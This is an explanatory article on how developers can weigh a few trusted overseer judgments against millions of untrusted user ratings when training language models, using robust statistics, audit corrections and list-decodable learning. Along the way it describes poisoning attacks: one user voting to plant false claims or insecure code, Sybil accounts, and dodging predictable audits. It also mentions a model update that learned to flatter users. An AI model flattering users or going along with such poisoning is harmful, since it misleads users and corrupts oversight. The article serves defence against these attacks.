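# Combining a small trusted training signal with large volumes of untrusted user feedback

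## Two streams of feedback: few trusted judgments, many untrusted ratings

Companies often keep training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on data from their use after release. The feedback for this training comes in two streams of very unequal size. The smaller stream comes from an overseer (the developer's own staff, or annotators whom the developer trains and checks), who judges a small number of answers carefully. These judgments are expensive and mostly right. The larger stream comes from users, through thumbs up and thumbs down, emoji, corrections, complaints, or simply continuing the conversation. User reactions cost almost nothing and arrive by the million, but any one of them may be careless, biased or malicious.

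The problem is how to learn from both a trusted signal and untrusted feedback. The *trusted signal* is a set of k judgments that the overseer made or checked. *Untrusted feedback* is whatever users send, n items in all. Much of the theory comes from robust statistics, the decades-old study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data is bad.

### The training loop

The developer deploys a model, and users talk to it and react to some of its answers. The overseer samples a few answers and judges them, often by picking the better of two replies to the same prompt. The developer then fits a scoring function to the judgments and reactions, trains the model to give answers that score well, tests the result and deploys it. Users then react to the new model, so a mistake learned in one round affects the feedback collected in the next.

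Meta ran a loop of this kind for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model, eight of them deployed to the public after July 2024. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company ships a new version as often as every five hours.

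The scoring function needs some explanation. No formula tells a computer which of two answers a person would prefer, so the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, sets out the usual form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

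P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the recorded choices. For a single comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, in which case training pushes the scores strongly in the other direction. After the reward model is trained, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the scores only approximate real quality. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut,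 skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

User reactions rarely come in pairs. When they don't, a developer can train a classifier to predict the chance of a given reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained one on a million examples to predict heart emoji, which users attach to roughly one message in a thousand.

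In all these variants, the loss is a sum over individual examples, and each example moves the scores toward agreement with it. The formula does not depend on who supplied each example.

### Four ways in which user feedback goes wrong

Some errors in user feedback are random. A user may tap the wrong icon, misread the answer, or be in a bad mood. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from coding sessions so noisy that training needed large batches to make progress. Large batches are the right fix for random noise because the errors average out.

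Shared bias is different because many users err in the same direction. People like agreement, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, lists user feedback among the likely causes. People also dislike refusals, including correct ones. Han and colleagues observed that their heart-emoji model penalized valid refusals, and filtering the training data for safety barely helped.

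In a targeted attack, someone sends feedback to change a particular behaviour. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* needs only one ordinary user account that can send prompts and vote. The attacker prompts the model until it happens to produce the desired false claim or insecure code, then votes for that output and against the alternatives. Having many users gives little protection, since few of them will ever vote on the same obscure topic.

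Finally, in a Sybil attack, one party opens many accounts to count as many users. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point to artists and firms that fake good reviews for themselves and bad ones for their rivals. Capping the number of ratings per account does little to stop someone who can open more accounts.

Averaging removes only the random noise. Suppose each user's rating of an answer is its true quality, plus a bias b that all users share, plus an independent random error with standard deviation s. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

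b² + s²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If s is one point and b is 0.2 points, the average of a hundred ratings has a random error of about 0.1 points. With a million ratings, the random error falls to 0.001 points, but the average is still 0.2 points from the truth and its margin of error is deceptively narrow. Attackers' errors don't average out either, because they are not independent errors around the truth. If a fraction λ of the ratings is corrupt (the *contamination rate*), the average moves by λ times the distance between the average false rating and the average honest one, however large n is. An attacker can raise λ with Sybil accounts.

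### Counting every judgment equally

The simplest way to combine the streams is to pool them and give every judgment the same weight. If the overseer provides 1,000 trusted judgments and users provide 1,000,000, the overseer has about 0.1% of the influence.

Suppose all of these judgments concern one choice, between a candid answer and a flattering one. The overseer prefers the candid answer all 1,000 times, and 60% of users prefer the flattering one. Adding the overseer's judgments to the users' raises the candid answer's share of the vote from 40% to only 40.06%. A reward model fitted to the pooled data will score the flattering answer higher, and the overseer would have to supply more than 200,000 judgments, all favoring the candid answer, to reverse that.

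The obvious repair is to set the influence of each stream by hand:

L = (1 − w) × (average loss over the k trusted judgments) + w × (average loss over the n user judgments)

Here w, the *user weight*, is the untrusted feedback's total share of influence. Pooling is equivalent to setting w = n / (n + k), which is 0.999 in the example. The candid answer in the example wins whenever w is below 5/6.

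But that threshold depends on the 60% and on the overseer having looked at this particular choice. A small w also gives user feedback little weight on the many prompts that the overseer never saw, where it is the only evidence. The right w is hard to choose because it depends on how corrupt the user feedback is, which the developer does not know.

In practice, developers try a few values of w. Han and colleagues kept a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models built on expert annotation, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart-emoji score. As a share of the total, that makes w equal to 0, about 9% or about 23%. Helpfulness fell further at 0.3 than at 0.1, and they judged 0.1 the better balance. Nie and colleagues were more cautious and made preferences from trained annotators the primary reward, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive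 filtering. Both decisions are sensible, but neither guarantees what will happen if user feedback gets worse.

### Mean, median and breakdown point

A better way of averaging might make the choice of w less delicate. Suppose one answer receives ratings of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7.4 and the median, the middle value, is 7. If a vandal changes the 9 to 1,000, the mean rises to 205.6 but the median stays at 7. The vandal would have to falsify three of the five ratings to move the median to any value they chose.

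The *breakdown point* of an estimator makes this comparison precise. It is the fraction of corrupted data beyond which someone can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since one extreme value is enough in a sample of any size, while the median's is one half. This is why, as *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) notes, the standard advice for low-dimensional data is to use the median.

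Real rating scales have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far false ratings can move the mean. False ratings can also move the median. If 40% of ratings are false and all of them are higher than the honest ones, the median of the whole set is at the 83rd percentile of the honest ratings, and if 49% are false, it is at the 98th.

This pattern holds even for the best possible estimator. In *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024) studied the best achievable accuracy when the honest data have standard deviation at most s. Up to a constant factor, corruption adds an error of s × √(λ / (1 − 2λ)), however much data is collected. This expression is about 0.35s at λ = 0.1, 1.4s at 0.4 and 5s at 0.49, and it grows without limit as λ approaches one half.

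### The two-worlds argument

The barrier at one half applies to every possible aggregation method, for a simple reason. Let α, the *clean fraction*, be the share of users who are reliable, and suppose it is at most one half. Consider two possible worlds, one in which answer A is better and one in which answer B is better. We divide the users into three groups.

| Group | Share of users | What they report | If A is better | If B is better |
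|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | A | honest | lying |
| 2 | α | B | lying | honest |
| 3 | 1 − 2α | the same mix in both worlds | unreliable | unreliable |

In the world where A is better, group 1 tells the truth and group 2 lies by reporting exactly what honest users would report if B were better. In the world where B is better, groups 1 and 2 swap roles. Group 3 behaves the same way in both worlds and is empty when α is one half. Each world contains the promised share α of honest users.

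Every account gives the same feedback in both worlds. An aggregation rule takes that feedback as its input, so it must return the same answer in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in one of them. A rule that chooses randomly is still wrong at least half the time in at least one world. The argument doesn't depend on the number of users, so collecting more ratings doesn't help.

The same reasoning applies to numerical ratings. Suppose honest ratings average 3 in one world and 3 + D in the other, and liars again imitate the honest users of the opposite world. Any single estimate misses one of the two averages by at least D/2, and D can be as large as the scale allows. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives this version for α = 1/2, where the false data have the same distribution as the real data, only shifted. For users who rate many items, Steinhardt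 and colleagues describe liars who copy the honest raters' pattern with the items shuffled. Checking whether users agree with one another then can't identify the liars, because they agree among themselves as well as the honest users do.

A company may also have information beyond the ratings, such as payment details, the age of accounts, or a prior belief that A is better. This can help only to the extent that liars cannot fake it, and then it is itself a small trusted signal from outside the ratings. Many real users do not coordinate so perfectly, but shared bias can produce the same confusion without a conspiracy. If half the users sincerely prefer flattery, their ratings look just like those of honest users in a world where the flattering answer is better.

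The figure of one half is also optimistic, because it holds only if honest users always get the question right. If each casts a single vote and is right only 60% of the time, liars can force an even split in both worlds whenever the clean fraction is 5/6 or less.

A trusted judgment on the disputed question breaks the tie, because the overseer's report differs between the worlds. Very few such judgments are needed. If nine independent checks are each correct 90% of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand, and the number of checks needed does not rise with n. But the checks must cover questions whose answers differ between the worlds; checking arithmetic will not settle whether users have been rewarding bad medical advice. With more than two candidate worlds, the same idea leads to list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least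 one of them accurate. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, describe the same boundary for data of mixed quality. If every item has at least an even chance of corruption, estimation is impossible in general, even when the statistician knows each item's exact chance, but a small set of trusted items can make it possible again.

### The trusted-only baseline

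A developer could train on the trusted signal alone and discard the user feedback. The performance a learner reaches this way is the *trusted-only baseline*, the case w = 0. Any method of combining the streams should be compared with this baseline, because it is always available and users cannot corrupt it. A method can beat naive pooling by a wide margin and still do worse than the trusted-only baseline.

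The baseline of using only trusted judgments can be hard to beat. A thousand independent yes-or-no judgments estimate a proportion with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A million user votes reduce that error to 0.05 points, but a shared bias of two points would still make their estimate less accurate. Charikar and colleagues note that without assumptions about the untrusted data, adding it cannot reduce the amount of trusted data a learner needs. Any improvement on the baseline therefore depends on an assumption about the users, such as a minimum fraction who provide clean data.

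Still, a thousand judgments cover few of the topics that millions of people raise, and users notice things that models miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them. A large model repaired 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% with simulated user feedback, while a small model repaired 42.7% and 77.9%. Feedback from real conversations gave similar gains, but in that test the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with human annotators. The models also judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question. The rest was personal taste, such as a request for a vegan pasta recipe.

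Training on such feedback has produced less consistent results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), it raised scores on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured revisions that repaired single answers, and they compared against a model that received no outside judgment, which is a weaker baseline than a model trained on a thousand reliable judgments.

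## Estimation theory: how much weight user feedback earns

The right user weight w is much easier to find if we first assume that the developer knows how corrupt the user feedback is. For example, the overseer's judgments might be clean, while 1% of ratings from long-standing customers and 2% of ratings from new accounts are bad. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked out how best to use such knowledge.

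In this model, each item i has its own contamination rate λ_i, the probability that an attacker replaces it. Otherwise, the item is an honest draw from a distribution whose mean the developer wants to know. The attacker may look at all the honest data first and coordinate the replacements. The developer does not need exact rates, because estimates that are right to within a constant factor change the error guarantee by only a constant factor.

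### Bias, variance and the cutoff

In a weighted average, item i has weight v_i and the weights add up to 1. Every item lies within r of the middle of the scale, so r is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance.

The bias comes from the attacker. A false item can sit at most 2r from the truth, and item i is false with probability λ_i, so the bias is at most 2r × Σ v_i λ_i. The variance comes mostly from honest noise, which contributes a multiple of r² × Σ v_i². Because the attacker can coordinate the false items, they add to the variance as well, by a further multiple of (Σ v_i λ_i)². Adding everything up and rounding the constants gives

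expected squared error ≤ 7r² × [ Σ v_i² + 3 (Σ v_i λ_i)² ]

The first sum is small when the weight is spread over many items, and the second sum is small when the weight is on clean items. A large, dirty dataset lowers the first sum and raises the second.

The weights that minimise the bound are

v_i = max(0, β − 3Λλ_i)

where Λ = Σ v_j λ_j is the average contamination of the mix and β is whatever constant makes the weights add up to 1. An item's weight falls in a straight line as its contamination rises, and past a cutoff it is zero. To find the cutoff, the developer sorts the items from cleanest to dirtiest and adds them one at a time. It stops when the next item's rate is at least (1 + 3Σλ_j²) / (3Σλ_j), where the sums run over the items already included.

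The value of a batch of feedback depends on what other data the developer has. Suppose the developer has 100 trusted judgments, 10,000 ratings from long-standing customers (λ = 0.01) and a million from new accounts (λ = 0.02). With the first two groups included, the cutoff is (1 + 3) / 300, or about 0.013. The new accounts' λ is above this, so their million ratings get no weight, although 98% of them are honest. Without the customers' ratings, the same million would get 89% of the weight and cut the error bound about ninefold.

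### Why no estimator does much better

A cruder rule does nearly as well as these weights: pick a threshold t, keep every item with contamination at most t, and take the plain average. If N(t) is the number of items kept, the squared error is at most a constant times r² × (1/N(t) + t²). With the best threshold this becomes

r² × min over t of (1/N(t) + t²)

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that this is the minimax rate for data on a bounded scale, up to a constant factor, so no method can guarantee a much smaller worst-case error. In their simulations with 10,000 items, the smooth weights did only slightly better than the hard cutoff.

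The proof refines the two-worlds argument. Suppose every honest rating is either the lowest or the highest on the scale, and the highest comes up with probability ½ − δ in one world and ½ + δ in the other. An attacker who replaces an item with probability of about 2δ or more can mix in just enough opposite ratings to make it look like a fair coin toss in both worlds, so the item carries no information about which world is real. Only items replaced with lower probability can help tell the worlds apart, and if there are fewer than about 1/δ² of them, chance variation hides the difference.

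### Trusted judgments and one pool of users

The case that matters most here has k trusted judgments with contamination zero and n user ratings that all have contamination λ. Spreading the user weight w evenly over the users, and 1 − w evenly over the trusted judgments, turns the bracket in the error bound into

(1 − w)²/k + w²/n + 3w²λ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w = (1/k) / (1/k + 1/n + 3λ²)

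At this w the bracket equals (1 − w)/k, while the trusted-only baseline gives 1/k. So w is also the fraction by which user feedback lowers the error bound. With a million user ratings, the formula gives these values:

| Trusted judgments (k) | Contamination (λ) | User weight (w) | Error bound compared with trusted-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 8% lower |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | about 34 times lower |
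| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.08% lower |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25% lower |

These figures compare upper bounds with loose constants, so an improvement of 8% or even 25% is too small to rely on, though a factor of 34 is more convincing.

User data helps much only when 3λ² is well below 1/k, so λ must be below roughly 1/√k. This limit is 10% for a hundred trusted judgments and 1% for ten thousand, so more trusted data raises the standard that user data must meet. The number of users matters little. At λ = 0.01 and k = 100, the first 10,000 user ratings lower the bound 26-fold, and the next 990,000 only increase that to 34-fold.

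The same reasoning applies to shared bias. With the random error of one point and the shared bias of 0.2 points from the earlier example, the average of 25 trusted ratings is as accurate as the average of infinitely many user ratings, since 1/25 = 0.2². Corruption is worse when it happens all at once. If a logging fault or a takeover of the rating system spoils the entire user stream with probability λ, the expected squared error contains w²λ instead of w²λ², and the condition tightens from λ < 1/√k to λ < 1/k.

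### Many dimensions

These numbers concern a single quantity, such as the quality of one answer. A reward model has to learn a great many things, and the trusted judgments are spread thinly over them. For the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and for linear regression, the upper bound of Chaudhuri and colleagues becomes a multiple of

min over t of (d/N(t) + t²)

For d dimensions, the threshold for λ rises to about √(d/k). With 10,000 trusted judgments and 100 dimensions, user feedback is still worth having when up to 10% of it is corrupt, compared with 1% for a single quantity. This fits the intuition that users are most useful on topics the overseer has barely covered.

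In one dimension the Gaussian result is tight up to constants, but in d dimensions the lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √d, and nobody knows in general which is right. So in high dimensions only one direction of the rule is proven. User data helps when contamination is below √(d/k), but it may also help when contamination is higher. In semi-verified learning, which pairs a small verified dataset with a mostly unreliable one, existing algorithms achieve errors that do not grow with d, so the upper bound is too pessimistic there.

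The constants are also far from practical. The Gaussian proof applies only when d/N(t) + t² is below about 1/432,450, so even perfectly clean data would need at least 432,450 items per dimension. The theorem describes how the error scales, but a developer cannot use it to calculate a value of w.

### Correcting the users' average with audits

All of this requires an estimate of λ, and a patient attacker can behave well until the estimate is low. A developer can learn trust scores from users' records, but another method needs no contamination rate. The overseer *audits* a random subset of the items users have rated, establishing their true quality. The developer then measures how far the user ratings were off on those items and corrects the overall average by that amount.

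Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have a few real measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. It assumes nothing about the quality of the predictions, so user ratings can take their place. If f is the user rating of an item and y the overseer's judgment of it, the estimate of average quality is

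(average of f over all n items) + (average of y − f over the k audited items)

Suppose users give a million answers an average of 7.8. On 400 audited answers the users' average is 7.7 and the overseer's is 6.9. The measured discrepancy is −0.8, and the corrected estimate is 7.0. Whatever the users' errors are, the estimate is unbiased, because the audited items are a fair sample of all the items. Its variance is

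Var(f)/n + Var(y − f)/k

The first term is negligible when n is large. The second grows with how much the discrepancy varies from item to item. A uniform error of 0.8 points does no harm, because a handful of audits would reveal it exactly. If f and y have equal variance and correlation ρ, then Var(y − f) is smaller than Var(y) only when ρ is above ½. Below that, the corrected estimate is worse than the average of the audits alone.

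Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repaired this weakness with a tuning coefficient c:

(average of y over the audited items) + c × (average of f over all items − average of f over the audited items)

With c = 0 this is the trusted-only baseline, and with c = 1 it is the plain correction. The best choice is c = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + k/n) Var(f)), and when n is much larger than k the variance falls to

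(Var(y)/k) × (1 − ρ²)

Each audit is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) audits without user feedback. That is about 1.1 audits at a correlation of 0.3, 2 at 0.7, and 5 at 0.9. Only the square of ρ matters, so users who consistently prefer the worse answer are as informative as those who consistently prefer the better one.

The gain is modest compared with the 34-fold improvement in the table. The error still shrinks only as 1/k, and a billion more ratings of the same quality would not change that. In return, bad user data makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong. *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (Kaul and Gordon, 2024) makes the same tradeoff in medicine, where the trusted data are randomised trials and the untrusted data come from sources such as patient databases. If the databases are misleading, the predicted range for a treatment's effect gets wider but still contains the true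 effect at the stated rate.

### The cost of tuning

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their intervals "always improve" on those from the labeled data alone, but this guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of audits grows. With few audits, the developer has to estimate c from the same scarce data, and errors in c add variance. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect exactly in *No Free Lunch*. For Gaussian data, tuning beats the trusted-only baseline only if the correlation is above 1/√(k − 2), which is 0.33 for 11 audits and 0.1 for 102.

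A developer with a few hundred audits risks little by using the correction, even if the user ratings are worthless. In a version that estimates c on one half of the audits and applies it to the other half, worthless ratings raise the variance by a factor of 1 + 2/(k − 2), or about 2% for a hundred audits.

If the same audits are used to choose c and to compute the margin of error, the confidence interval is always narrower than the trusted-only one, even when the estimate is worse. Mani and colleagues tested this on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, where the correlation was 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals computed from the labels alone.

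### What the audits must be like

The audited items must be a random sample of the items the correction covers. Auditing only the answers that users complain about would measure the discrepancy only for those answers. A developer may still check suspicious items more often, as long as it knows each item's chance of selection and divides that item's discrepancy by that chance when averaging.

Attackers also must not be able to tell which items the overseer will audit. If they can, they will rate those items honestly and lie about the rest. The measured discrepancy will then be zero, so the correction will remove none of the attack's effect. The simplest defence is to draw the audit sample after the ratings have come in, when nobody can change them.

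Even perfectly accurate audits correct errors in user feedback only on average. Suppose an attacker targets a topic that makes up one in 10,000 conversations, as the single-account attack in *LLM Hypnosis* might. A random audit of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of including none on that topic. The estimate is unbiased across all possible samples, but the false ratings on that topic will probably go uncorrected in the one the overseer draws. Auditing rare and dangerous topics at a higher rate helps if the developer can list them in advance.

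### The correction in model training

In training, the same formula applies to losses or gradients (the direction in which an example pushes the model). The developer computes the loss on the trusted judgments, adds c times the loss on all the user feedback, and subtracts c times the loss that the users' verdicts would give on the audited items. On average, this subtraction removes the errors users would have taught the model.

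Researchers have mostly studied how to combine trusted and untrusted signals using automatic feedback that is easy to produce, rather than feedback from users. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how developers run reinforcement learning, lists several corrections for misleading rewards. One comes from *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to solve machine-learning problems. Running an agent's solution to score it is slow, so a language model predicts the score, and the system runs only about 10% of the groups of solutions.

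From these real results the method learns a monotone curve (one that never decreases) from predicted scores to true ones, and refits it as training goes on. It then weights the two streams by their reliability, so that real runs count for more when the predictions get worse. The test scores below are average percentiles on the leaderboards of data-science competitions that the agents had not trained on:

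| Training signal | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Predicted and real scores, mixed without correction | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Mixed, reliability weights only | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Mixed, corrected scores only | 15.7 | 19.4 |
| Mixed, both | 16.4 | 21.6 |
| Real scores for everything | 15.2 | 18.8 |

Simply adding trusted data helped little. Correcting the bias helped more than reweighting, which agrees with the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which uncorrected bias causes error that no amount of training removes. The full method also needed less than a third of the computing time of real runs. The table has no trusted-only baseline, which would be training on the 10% of real results alone. The closest comparison is a test on a simulated robot arm, where the success rate was 38.3% with training on real outcomes alone, 39.2% with predictions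 alone, and 41.2% with both.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators that learn from a few human preferences and many synthetic ones. As one would expect of a bias correction, the gains over uncorrected training were largest where the synthetic labels disagreed most with people, but the comparison is again with naive use of those labels. Nobody tried to deceive the system in either experiment. A curve from predicted to true scores would not stop an attacker who inflates the scores of a few chosen outputs, because honest outputs with the same scores would dominate the fit.

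### Leaving some of the bias in

Weighting can produce large gains but needs to know the contamination rate, while the audit correction is safe but can never escape the 1/k limit. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, put both into one formula. Let B be the bias of the cheap labels, and let S/k be the variance that remains after the best unbiased correction. With unlimited cheap labels, the best fraction of the bias to leave in is

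(S/k) / (S/k + B²)

This is the formula for w with B² in place of 3λ². If the bias is much smaller than √(S/k), training should rely almost entirely on the cheap labels. If it is much larger, the formula approaches the unbiased correction. In a test that trained a model at each of many settings, neither the trusted-only baseline nor any unbiased correction was the most accurate, whether the cheap labels were accurate or biased.

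B is hard to measure. An overseer who estimates the bias of an average from k audits gets a standard error of at least √(S/k), so any bias small enough to be worth leaving in is too small for the audits to detect reliably. Mani and colleagues point out that methods that mix a biased estimate with an unbiased one tend to do badly when the bias is about this size. Frankel and colleagues get around the problem by pooling evidence over many training steps, but their guarantee assumes a fresh batch of trusted labels at every step, and a developer who is short of labels has to reuse them. Mixing in the feedback without a reliable measure of its bias may be reasonable for AI judges with stable habits, but it gives up the main advantage of auditing against an attacker who can keep the bias just below the detectable level.

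### When trusted data come from somewhere else

So far the trusted judgments have covered the same kind of material as the user feedback. In practice, annotators often work on prompts the developer wrote, while users ask about other things. A model can then match the overseer perfectly on the test prompts and still do badly in real use.

The standard tool for this problem is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns a classifier that trains on a little data from the target (the setting where the developer wants good performance) and a lot of data from some other source. Treating the trusted judgments as the target data and the user feedback as the source, with total weight w, the bound has the form

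extra error ≤ C × √((1 − w)²/k + w²/n) + 2w × D

The extra error is measured against the best classifier available for the target, and C grows with the complexity of the classifiers being considered. The mismatch D has two parts. One measures how easily a classifier could tell the two sets of prompts apart, and the other is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both sets.

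When n is very large, the right-hand side is close to C(1 − w)/√k + 2wD. This is linear in w, so the best weight is at one end of the range. User feedback should get nearly all the weight if D is below C/(2√k), and none if D is above it. Since C grows roughly as √d, where d now measures the complexity of the classifiers, the threshold is again of order √(d/k), but it now applies to mismatch rather than contamination.

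The developer can estimate the first part of D by comparing prompts, without any judgments. The second part is harder to estimate because attackers who rate ordinary prompts dishonestly change the verdicts but not how the prompts look. The developer can detect them only with trusted judgments on those prompts.

The bound also assumes that the trusted data come from the target. If the target is the overseer's verdict on what users really ask, annotators' judgments on invented prompts differ from it in the questions, and user ratings differ from it in who judges. Each stream then has its own mismatch, D_trusted and D_user, and the second term becomes 2(1 − w)D_trusted + 2wD_user. The trusted-only baseline keeps an error of up to 2D_trusted however many judgments the overseer adds, so user feedback can outperform even a very large trusted set if D_user is smaller than D_trusted.

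Drawing the audits at random from real conversations, which the correction already requires, removes the mismatch in prompts. The mismatch over time remains, because each round of training changes the model's answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats a related case, in which the few human labels and the many AI labels concern responses from different distributions, and proposes a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for the AI judge's bias. Without such a method, a company that ships a new model every few hours would have to audit at the same pace or rely on judgments of answers that its current model no longer gives.

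## Learning theory when most of the feedback is bad

When each item contains many numbers, the pattern the items form can reveal a great deal, even if 90% of them are false. The weighting rules of estimation theory ignore this pattern and give all items from one source the same weight.

Suppose each user fills in a form that rates the model on d qualities, such as accuracy in medicine or politeness in French, so that each form is a point in d-dimensional space. The honest forms scatter around their average μ with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The developer wants to find μ. A fraction α of the n forms are honest, and the rest may contain anything. The developer also has k trusted forms from people known to be honest. The trusted-only baseline averages these k forms and estimates μ with an error of about σ√(d/k), because each of the d coordinates adds σ²/k to the squared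 distance.

### Lists of answers and verified examples

If honest users are in the minority, the two-worlds argument rules out a single reliable answer. The data can also fit more than two worlds. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives the example of 1/α equally large clusters that are far apart, where α is the fraction of users who are honest. At α = 0.25, any of the four clusters could be the honest one, so a learner has to report all four averages.

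List-decodable learning, which Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced in 2008, lets the learner return several candidate answers. Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. In their own semi-verified model, the learner must return a single answer but has some trusted data. It receives n untrusted items, of which an unknown subset of αn come from the honest distribution, and k verified items that all come from it. In both models, the attacker may study the honest items before choosing the false ones.

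A learner of either kind can be used to build one of the other kind. Given a list of m candidates, the developer compares them in pairs. For each pair, the developer projects the average of the k trusted forms onto the line through the two candidates and checks which side of the midpoint it falls on. The noise along that line is only σ/√k, however large d is. The chance of choosing the wrong candidate falls exponentially with k, so about log m trusted forms are enough if the candidates are well separated.

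In the other direction, suppose a learner needs k trusted forms and has none. It can draw k untrusted forms at random and treat them as trusted. They are all honest with probability α^k, so a list of the answers from about (1/α)^k attempts probably includes a right one. With α = 0.25 and k = 5, the list has about 1,000 answers. This is a poor way to build a list, but it is useful for proving limits. If every adequate list for a problem has at least M answers, a semi-verified learner needs at least about log M / log(1/α) trusted forms.

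### Blending in or standing out

The list can be short because an attacker can move the average only a little with false forms that resemble the honest ones. To move it further, the attacker must submit forms different enough to make up a separate cluster, and the learner can give that cluster its own place on the list.

The average of any large part of the honest forms is close to μ, the average of them all. If the part is a fraction β of the honest forms, the two averages differ by at most σ/√β, so the average of any half is within 1.4σ of μ, and the average of any tenth is within 3.2σ. A single honest form is typically much farther from μ, at a distance of σ√d, or about 32σ when d is 1,000.

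Charikar and colleagues turn this property into a simple procedure. A group of at least αn forms is stable if every subset of at least α²n/2 of them has an average within δ of the whole group's. The learner lists stable groups one at a time, and each new group must share fewer than α²n/2 forms with every group already on the list. This limit on overlap keeps the list to at most about 2/α groups.

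When no further group qualifies, the honest forms must share at least α²n/2 forms with some listed group, since otherwise they would qualify themselves. The average of the shared forms is within δ of both groups' averages, which are therefore within 2δ of each other. The shared forms are at least a fraction α/2 of the honest ones, so we can take δ = σ√(2/α). One answer on the list is therefore within 2σ√(2/α) of μ, an error of order σ/√α.

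Searching through every possible group would take exponential time. The practical version gives each form its own estimate of μ and minimises the total misfit between forms and estimates, plus a penalty on the size of the smallest ellipse around all the estimates. False forms can influence the estimates of honest forms only by stretching this ellipse.

If the ellipse is small enough, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it looks for outliers. For each form, it computes how much worse the fit would be if the form's estimate had to be an average of the estimates of at least αn/2 forms. An honest form has many similar forms around it, so its fit hardly changes. A form that was stretching the ellipse almost alone fits much worse, and the algorithm lowers its weight in proportion. It then solves the problem again with the new weights. Honest forms also lose some weight, but never more than half of their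 combined total. Finally, the algorithm clusters the estimates and repeats everything inside each cluster, halving the radius each time.

The algorithm returns a list of about 1/α candidates, one of which is within a multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of μ, if n is at least d/α. It runs in polynomial time and needs only a lower bound on α.

Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the error here, σ/√α, equals the trusted-only baseline's error, σ√(d/k), when k = αd. With 1,000 qualities and 10% honest forms, combining user feedback with a handful of trusted forms is as accurate as averaging about 100 trusted forms. A developer who already has several hundred trusted forms would do better to average them and ignore the list.

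### Why more data does not reduce the error

The error σ/√α does not depend on n. Unlimited data of the same kind would reveal the exact mixture of honest and false forms, but not which part of it is honest. The honest forms might be a representative tenth of the data or the tenth that lies farthest out in some direction, and the averages of these two groups can differ by about σ/√α.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this error is essentially the best possible for short lists if the learner knows only a bound on the spread of the honest data. If the honest data follow a Gaussian distribution with known spread, the limit drops to order σ√(ln(1/α)). At α = 0.01, this is about 2σ instead of 10σ.

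To get closer to this limit, their algorithm looks for outliers using polynomials of degree t instead of simple variances. The error is then roughly σ × α^(−1/(2t)), and the data needed grows like d raised to a multiple of t. At α = 0.01, raising t from 1 to 2 cuts the error from 10σ to about 3σ. They also gave evidence that no algorithm in a broad class can do much better with far fewer resources.

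An error of 2σ in the average is twice the typical spread of honest opinion in any one direction, so even the best candidate on the list might be a poor description of the users.

### Longer lists with smaller errors

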